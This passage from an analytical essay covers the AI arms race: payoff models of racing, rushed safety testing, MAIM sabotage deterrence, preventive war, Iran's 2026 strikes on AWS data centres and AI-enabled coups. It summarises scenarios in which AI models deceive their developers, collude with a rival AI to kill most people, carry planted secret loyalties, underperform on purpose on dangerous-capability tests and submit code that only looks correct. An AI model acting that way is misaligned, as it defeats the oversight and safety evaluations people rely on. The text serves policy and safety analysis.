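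If winning the race would give a decisive advantage, the winner is also more likely to lose control of its AI. Since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, such an advantage would probably require a sudden jump in ability, which would leave developers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army. Even if developers kept control, the few Americans in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of their country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

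Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two payoffs the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state did.)

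Let *q* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still make holding back the better choice.

The result depends on giving the winner of the race a payoff of only 2. If winning alone were worth 12, each state would race even if it were certain that the other would not. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think that an American victory would probably go well, while Katzke and Futerman think that war, loss of control or tyranny would probably spoil it. But they do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, and without that estimate nobody can say which payoff is closer to the truth.

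They also describe a case in which a rational government would go ahead. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. It will then choose the 10% risk, even though the whole world would share it.

The argument is strongest against anyone who expects the winner to take everything. Anthropic partly avoids it by denying that the competition will end with one side winning for good. But if Anthropic is right, coming second is also less disastrous, and there is less reason to hurry.

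### How competition leads to early deployment

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that competition is already causing AI systems to be deployed early, before anyone knows they are safe.

Safety testing is the last step before release, so when training takes longer than planned and a competitor is about to release a model, the easiest way to meet the launch date is to test for less time. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Employees told the Washington Post that in May 2024 the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that it had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful.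 In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, when it had once given them months.

Brundage finds the same trend in the reports that companies publish with their models. By 2025, these reports described external testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that companies have become better at testing, which could explain some of the change. But he argues that if this explained all of the change, companies would catch more faults before release, and serious faults still reach the public. His argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because newer models do more things for more people and so have more ways to go wrong.

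One of his examples is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it, because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a trial had liked it. More time would not have helped unless OpenAI had also been willing to act on the testers' warning.

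OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if other developers did. Each has a reason to, since a careful developer that falls behind loses influence. Together, however, these clauses let the least careful company set the standard for all of them.

A company can also use a model internally long before releasing it. Outside testers usually see a model only shortly before release, by which time employees may have relied on it for weeks or months. The model may work on the company's own code and training systems, where a fault could do more harm than in a chat with a customer and fewer people would notice it. Withholding a powerful model from the public therefore removes only some of the danger, and it leaves the developer with an advantage nobody else has. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to assess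 the catastrophic risks of internal use.

The next step is to hand AI research itself to these models. Employees first let AI write code, then let it run experiments and eventually let it judge the results. Each step saves time, so a company that has people check everything will fall behind one that doesn't. Brundage notes that AI systems sometimes produce code that they expect a person to accept but that doesn't solve the problem. This causes a bug in an ordinary app, but in the code that trains or tests the next model, it could hide a dangerous flaw in that model. By 2026, AI agents had also broken into real companies' systems during security tests, so developers could not assume that a model would stay within its task.

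Armies buy new technology more slowly than companies do, but Brundage expects governments to find delay intolerable once their rivals adopt AI. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic, which has had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. That leaves little time to show that the capability is reliable. Exercises cannot fully reproduce a war in which a capable enemy is trying to deceive the system. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier models.

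Brundage's most alarming example is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares it with the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9% before most of them recovered within an hour. The exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards, which would be impossible with missile strikes. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not stop AI from producing the warnings and recommendations those people rely on.

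Competition can also correct mistakes, as when user complaints made OpenAI withdraw its flattering model. But customers have to see the fault and the company has to be able to undo it, so competition offers little protection against faults that are hidden in AI research or first appear in a war.

### Why two states might race against their own interests

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, built a model in which two states must choose how fast to develop AGI. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to get AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. If either state accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*.

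Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *c* is 15 and *x* is 0.2. If both hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, or 60. If one accelerates alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 15, or 69. The state it leaves behind can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 − 15, or 21. If both accelerate, each gets 60 − 15, or 45. A state's payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
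| Hold back | 60 | 21 |
| Accelerate | 69 | 45 |

Accelerating is better in both columns, so both states accelerate and get 45 each, although they would have got 60 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than *c*. In the example, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24.

If *c* rises to 30, a state that accelerates alone gets only 54, so each will hold back if it trusts the other to do so. But if it expects the other to accelerate, it will still prefer to race, because racing is worth 30 and holding back is worth only 6. A greater danger therefore makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. Katzke and Futerman believe that the world is in this second situation. Aschenbrenner's warnings about losing imply a large gap between *A* and *B*, which makes the first situation more likely.

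In the model, fear of catastrophe has no effect on a state that expects its rival to accelerate, because the full loss to both states is counted as soon as either one accelerates. A second reckless project would probably add to the danger in reality. In the example, it would have to add more than 24 to the second state's loss before that state preferred to hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that real states may disagree about the risks, or may benefit from coming second.

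They then let the states choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose that the states' earnings from AI in the meantime don't depend on their choices, and that if one cheats on an agreement to hold back, both accelerate in every later round. With the original *c* of 15, a state that cheats gets 69 if AGI arrives in that round and 45 if AGI arrives later, while holding back gets it 60. If the chance of AGI is 10% a round, cheating is worth 0.1 × 69 + 0.9 × 45, or 47.4, so holding back is better. If the chance is 80%, cheating is worth 64.2, so cheating is better. The agreement holds only if the chance is below 62.5% and each state can detect cheating. It is therefore most likely to fail when AGI seems close, which is also when acceleration is most dangerous.

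*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, published in June, reaches a gloomier result. In Root's basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play can help states cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's game when he adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control, and even then it consists of keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

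Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. All these models can show which beliefs would make a race rational, but not whether those beliefs are true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare for either outcome. They propose making US AI systems more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

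### The decision in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how these pressures might combine. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. Chinese spies steal one model, Agent-2, early in 2027. By September, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI research every week, and the company's human researchers can barely follow its work.

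A comment on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about Amodei's later essay, describes how the danger grows with each AI model. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, meaning that it wants what its developers want. Agent-3 is misaligned but does not work against its developers, while Agent-4 does work against them. The comment also points out that nobody could find evidence of misalignment before building a misaligned model. A government that waits for such evidence may therefore get it only when the dangerous system is already in use.

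In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving the company, and somebody leaks the news. A committee of ten executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. China's leading project is about two months behind.

In one ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve Agent-4's goals, and the successor wins the trust of the government and the military. The successor later makes a secret deal with China's AI, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

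In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it is dangerous and shuts it down. OpenBrain returns to an older model and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. It has time to do this because the president has given it the computing power of other American companies. People stay in control of AI, but a very small group controls the most powerful system in the world.

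The second ending supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead can buy time for safety. It also supports Katzke and Futerman's warning about what the winner might become, since OpenBrain gets that lead by taking over its competitors' compute. The scenario cannot show how likely either ending is, because its authors chose Agent-4's goals and decided whether the committee's measures work.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their dates several times. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was a better guess for AGI than 2027, and by November 2025 he had moved his estimate to around 2030. The group's new forecasting model, released that December, put full automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had. In the spring of 2026, after AI had improved faster than they expected, they moved their estimates earlier again.

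These changes hardly affect the story's logic, but they matter to governments estimating how long they have to negotiate. If Abraham and colleagues are right that agreements are hardest to keep when AGI seems near, a forecast that puts AGI too early could encourage a race.

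## Sabotage and preventive war over AI, 2025 and 2026

A state that expects to lose the race for superintelligence can try to wreck its rival's project instead of building faster. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that this threat could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later became head of AI at Meta. They expected the United States and China each to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate through AI, and thought both would hold back once they understood this. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it.

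### How MAIM would work

The argument starts with a state watching its rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may become strong enough to dictate terms to every other state. The watching state has a reason to intervene either way, and because of the commitment problem, no promise of good behaviour from the rival will reassure it.

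Hendrycks and colleagues think recursive self-improvement is especially dangerous when AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times as fast, a decade's worth of advances would take one year.

A state that wanted to stop this could take increasingly drastic steps:

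1. Espionage. Spies read a developer's messages and files. At most companies, one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough.
2. Covert sabotage. Bribed or blackmailed employees alter the training data, or hackers make chips fail more often and quietly spoil the training.
3. Open cyberattacks. Hackers delete code or shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply.
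4. Physical attacks on data centres or the power stations that feed them.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Nobody can fully predict how a training run will turn out, so a developer whose model disappoints may never learn that somebody interfered.

They also doubt that a state could protect its project. No defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and be hard to cool or enlarge. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

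Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first to stop a rival from finishing an AI project, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for keeping this stand-off stable. Each government should tell the other what would provoke which response, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Both should build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They should agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Inspections would separate dangerous research from ordinary services such as chatbots. An AI system might inspect each site and report only whether it obeyed the rules, which would protect the owner's secrets. The stand-off would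 last until states had better ways to check on each other.

The most questionable claim in the paper is that MAIM "already describes" relations between the AI powers. In their September reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. They also accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation. If fear of sabotage were already restraining anyone, companies would hardly announce such plans. The two countries can damage each other's projects, but this vulnerability becomes deterrence only when somebody holds back because of it.

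### Knowing when to strike

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how far the other's AI has advanced. Jason Ross Arnold objects that AI progress is hard to observe and that a sudden jump in ability could catch a state unprepared. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in a March 2025 commentary that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They add that security at most AI companies is so lax that capable spies can find out what the companies are doing.

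A declared policy of sabotage makes a false alarm more likely to end in an attack, though the dangers exist without MAIM too. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has begun a recursion, and that spies detect a real recursion 90% of the time but also report one in 10% of the years when there is none. Over 1,000 such years they would raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Inspections could make the alarms considerably more reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to make states accept inspections, but if so, a state would be most exposed to mistaken attacks before it agreed to them.

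There might also be too little time to respond. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most forecasts, and that if it were faster, states could agree on an earlier limit. That would leave more time, but it would also forbid research closer to companies' everyday work.

Other critics complain that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the start of a recursion is a red line, and that deterrence can work without precise limits anyway. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid.

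However, everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company hands its research to AI one task at a time. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments while a few employees approve the results, two governments could honestly disagree about whether the research is fully autonomous. But a precise limit shows an opponent how far it can safely go, according to Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

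### Whether the threat would deter anyone

A threatened state might spread its project over many sites or hide it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt this would work, at least for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too big and too hot to bury easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to remove all these weaknesses would fall behind in the race.

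Mueller argues that the United States may be less vulnerable than this suggests. Its AI industry is so large and has so much duplication that a few small attacks would not cripple it. China would have to hit many sites, which would look much more like the start of a war than a warning. Quietly sabotaging one company's training run is easier, but another American company might be only weeks behind.

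Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic problem. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and its rival has a 90% chance of stopping the project. If the state would lose only the project by failing, trying is worth 0.1 × 100, or 10, and giving up is worth nothing. To deter the attempt, failure would have to bring a further loss of about 11.1 or more, since 0.9 × 11.1 is about 10.

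Some of that extra loss would be money wasted on data centres that never produce the expected results. The rest would probably have to come from missiles, or from threats to things other than AI. Under MAIM, hacking alone may therefore be too weak to deter a determined state, and threats strong enough to do so could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the other state refused to stop. They say escalating sabotage would slow that state down and make it spend money on protection, and if it still carried on, everyone would know that it wanted to dominate. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of such threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the bid for dominance as the aggression and the sabotage as self-defence. But in a security dilemma both sides think they are defending themselves, so a government that considered its research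 peaceful would regard the sabotage as an attack.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, partly because the victim of a cyberattack may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. They are right about that effect, but unnecessary sabotage also needs to be discouraged, and Mueller points out that threats of retaliation mean little to an attacker who expects to stay hidden. A threat to sabotage the attacker's own AI in return would also mean little to a country that was losing the race. Such a country might gladly accept the loss of its own AI to destroy a rival's more valuable one, which the RAND researchers compare to trading a rook for a queen.

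### When a preventive attack becomes likely

In their 2025 working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would lead a government to attack a rival to stop it from developing AGI. They find that an attack is more likely if the government's leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first country with AGI to keep its lead.

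Explosive growth would worry a rival because a richer country can buy more of everything, including weapons. That threat develops slowly, though, and a poorer country with nuclear weapons can still defend itself. A decisive military advantage is much more frightening because it could end the rival's independence.

A faster change leaves the weaker state fewer alternatives to attacking. With ten years, it can build its own AI, find allies or negotiate, but if it has only three months, an attack may be the only response that would work in time.

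How much a state would risk depends most on whether its rival's lead would last. Suppose a country is six months behind and loses 10 units for each year that only its rival has AGI. If the rival's advantage disappears once the country catches up, the country would lose only 5 units by waiting. If the first country to build AGI keeps the advantage permanently, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, it would lose 100 by waiting. Its government might then accept 20 times as much damage to prevent that loss.

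Leaders would also have to believe that an attack would work. Delaying a rival by three months would do little for a country that is six months behind, unless it could attack again. Leaders who attacked a nuclear power would also have to accept some risk of losing their own cities. A July 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

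### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe

James Fearon, whose theory explains preventive war, does not think AGI could give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that such an advantage would require either a first strike that destroyed all those weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

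A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it properly. If the enemy has 100 weapons and each attack on one succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or 37%. Even if each attack succeeds 99.9% of the time, there is about a 10% chance that at least one weapon survives, which is enough to destroy a city.

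Cyberattacks might work better, because a single one could stop every launch at once. Fearon thinks states can largely prevent this by cutting their nuclear command systems off from outside networks. If an attack got through, its effects would probably be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

A perfect defence against nuclear attack looks even harder. An enemy can add cheap decoys to its missiles or deliver its bombs some other way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross oceans, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy could hunt them. They could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities along drug-smuggling routes.

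Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. AGI would make the stronger side stronger, but the outcome would still depend on how much risk of nuclear war each side would accept.

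This is the best reason to expect that the AI race will not end in conquest. But most of Fearon's countermeasures take years to build, and the threat could appear much faster if AI research speeds up. He accepts that AGI might weaken existing deterrents for a while and set off a dangerous arms race. He doubts that any leader would attack during that period, because the plan would still be untested and failure would be disastrous.

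Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence, however. Mueller argues that stability depends on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong.

RAND found some evidence for this in exercises that asked participants how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise cannot show what a president would do with real lives at stake. CNAS has given similarly aggressive advice, suggesting that Washington consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China is about to reach AGI first.

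Mueller advises American officials not to exaggerate what AGI could do in a war. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because claims of world-changing power attract investors. The advice is also hard to follow honestly if those claims might be true. The newsletter Import AI describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, because telling officials how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but not telling them seems crazy.

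China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results and put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The possibility of copying weakens the case for MAIM, because China would lose models it could learn from if it sabotaged them.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

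Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain years before AGI are the most dangerous, and she has another reason to want them to end quickly. She expects AGI to be a tool that could forecast how sanctions or a blockade would affect each side and what the other side might do next. If rival governments built such tools to common standards, they would agree more often on the likely consequences and misread each other less often. She estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so without an effort to speed up its development, the uncertainty could last for decades.

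Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk does not rise too much. A 1% chance of war each year adds up to a 14% chance over 15 years and a 5% chance over five. But if racing raises the yearly chance to 3%, the chance over five years is also 14%. Burdette and Demelash's finding about rapid change suggests that racing would raise the yearly chance, though nobody can say by how much.

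Better forecasts from AI systems might not prevent the war that Fearon's theory describes. An accurate forecast would only make a declining state more certain that it would soon be unable to resist its rival.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing a barrage of drones and missiles at the Gulf states. On 1 March, drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes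 hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which calls this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones, so that if a fire or a power cut stops one, the others can take over. But all the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, and the drones disabled two of the three in the Emirates. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps failed across the region. AWS told customers to move their work to other parts of the world, and the disruption did not spread beyond the Gulf.

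Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to learn what part such centres played in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, adds that the American armed forces run some of their computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude models. Several news organisations reported that the armed forces had used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. AWS would not comment on Iran's explanation, and it is not known whether the attack affected any American military work.

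Iran also had economic motives. It fired at its neighbours' refineries and tourist attractions too, and *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent, describes a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. In July the Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon's Bahrain site again. They called it a response to American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power station, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reported that by September some of Amazon's customers had lost their data for good.

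The attacks support Hendrycks and colleagues' assumption that data centres are vulnerable. Security at these sites consists mostly of fences, guards and cameras, which are useless against drones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that an attacker can shut down a whole site by knocking out some of its cooling units, without hitting the servers. The attacks also show that once a war is under way, a much weaker state will strike an American company's property abroad despite America's nuclear weapons.

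Iran's strikes on commercial cloud sites in neighbouring countries are poor evidence that China or the United States would attack the other's AI projects. Iran was already fighting for its survival. It did not say it wanted to slow American AI research, and the damage was never likely to. A peacetime Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas would be a much bigger step, because it could start a war between nuclear powers.

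AI companies in the Gulf face a more immediate danger. The Stargate campus planned for Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, and Iran has shown that it can hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, said that companies determined to build there might need missile defences. The cost of those defences would offset some of the savings from the region's cheap energy.

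The war itself is a closer precedent for MAIM than the attacks on Amazon. Hendrycks and Khoja had compared MAIM with America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's enemies followed much the same sequence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They spied on the programme, damaged its equipment with the Stuxnet computer worm, killed several of its scientists and, in June 2025, bombed its main sites. The war began eight months later, partly over the same programme, and was still going on in September 2026.

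Sabotage probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by years, but it did not settle the dispute, and Iran's enemies kept moving to more violent methods. They could do this because Iran had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so they would have much stronger reasons to stop early in an escalation. But if either misjudged how far the other would go, the damage could also be far greater.

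### Vulnerability or resilience

The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, draws partly on what made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that nobody can safely bid for dominance, but Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry harder to damage so that nobody is tempted to attack it.

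The Cold War supports both views. The superpowers agreed to limit missile defences because a country that felt safe behind a shield might attack. But they also put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, which made both sides safer because neither could win by striking first. It is unclear whether protecting an AI project would make an attack more likely, as a missile shield might, or less likely, as the submarines and silos did.

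Whether protecting an AI project prevents or provokes an attack depends mainly on whether Fearon is right that AGI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is, a protected project threatens nobody's survival, and protection makes an attack pointless. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, protection would take away a rival's last means of stopping the project, and the rival might attack before the protection was finished.

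Resilience also has practical limits. Mueller's chapter lists measures such as hiding facilities, hardening them and keeping spare capacity in allied countries. Most cost money immediately, and private companies may refuse to pay or to accept the delays. An attacker can also pick whatever remains unprotected. AWS had spare capacity in the Emirates but had planned for accidents, not war.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes another alternative to MAIM, which would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Mueller likewise thinks the United States should combine protection with reassurance, for example by talking to China about shared risks. He warns that the two can conflict, since sharing technology may reassure a rival but also make it better able to attack.

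A few measures would help under any of these strategies. Mueller's example is better methods for tracing secret attacks, which would make saboteurs easier to deter and could stop a government from blaming its rival for a training run that failed on its own.

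## How the winners could seize power at home, 2025 and 2026

Nuclear weapons may keep the winner of an AI race from conquering its rivals, but they don't protect its own citizens from a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI in place of the human supporters that earlier plotters needed. The most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. If their country also had a decisive advantage over other countries, they would take control of that too.

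### Why plotters have needed other people

Every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse to obey. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One of his commanders later testified that Yoon told him to drag the members out and that he did not carry out the order. Many soldiers held back, 190 members got inside and voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

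Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. Coups are rare in mature democracies because most soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI would let a plotter stage a coup with fewer people. Suppose a coup needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and only three people have to know, the chance is about 86%.

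The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. For a coup by force, AI would also have to control robots and drones that can replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of human-level AI. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI needs no more computing power than a human brain, which may be optimistic.

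### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

A leader could begin by asking for AI that openly obeys them. This can look reasonable, because a president is often commander-in-chief and somebody has to give military robots their orders. But an order may break the law, or the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army deploys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without clear instructions about which comes first. Military urgency makes this mistake more likely, because a general who expects the enemy to have robots within months is unlikely to wait another year for engineers to get the command structure right.

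A plotter who cannot make an AI system obey them openly might build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Planting one in a leading model takes a lot of technical work, and Forethought judged in 2025 that colleagues would probably notice. Once AI does the research, few people will be there to notice. A race makes detection harder still because it encourages secrecy. A developer that fears Chinese spies will let fewer people see its code and training data, so fewer people could discover that an executive had tampered with them. Tight security therefore protects the public only if it also restricts the people in charge.

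Even if the army and the civil service use no AI, a small group could gain power by keeping the best models to itself. Forethought expects developers to withhold the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, for much longer than they now hold back new models, perhaps from most of their own employees. Executives and senior officials could still demand full access. If AI research speeds up, getting access a few months late could leave everyone else far behind.

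Central control of compute would remove the developers best placed to notice an attempt to seize power. A government might merge the leading companies' computing power to get further ahead of China, as the president does in one ending of *AI 2027*. The merged project would have no commercial reason to share its best models, and nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check them. A country can lead without creating a monopoly. If four American companies are within weeks of one another, none of them has exclusive access to the most capable AI. Forethought advises against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, though it accepts that a single project might be more secure and have more time for safety.

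### Two paths to a coup

In 2017, OpenAI's founders worried about an "AGI dictatorship". Forethought describes how the head of an AI company might establish one. In its scenario, the chief executive replaces most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. There may be no law against planting a secret loyalty in a model, so the chief executive orders these systems to plant one in the next model. That model plants it in its successor, and so on. The models deliberately do badly when outsiders test them for dangerous skills. Because they are the best available, contractors use them to design the army's drones. Once the army depends on the drones, the chief executive orders them to seize the capital.

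This path requires the army to rely heavily on one developer, and the hidden loyalty has to go undetected in every audit for years. In another version, the company grows rich, fills its factories with robots, and switches the factories to making tiny armed drones when the government tries to break it up. This requires no hidden loyalty, but the factories are easy to see, and a government would have good reason to act long before the company was stronger than its army.

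A head of state already has legal authority over the army and the police. In Forethought's example, a president puts all frontier AI under a new agency on national security grounds and keeps the most capable systems for personal use. These systems help the president's party win large majorities, watch the population and pick out opponents to take to court. The president then stages a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Nobody is strong enough to object by the time the president dissolves the legislature.

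A president looks more likely to seize power than a company does. Elected leaders have weakened courts and electoral commissions in several countries without any help from AI. Most of the steps don't require robots, and many might be legal. With cheap AI labour, a government could enforce old laws it never had the staff to apply, and use them mainly against its enemies. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, as some governments of oil-rich countries do.

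### What the safeguards would prevent

Forethought proposes rules for developers and governments, most of which are aimed at a particular path to a coup:

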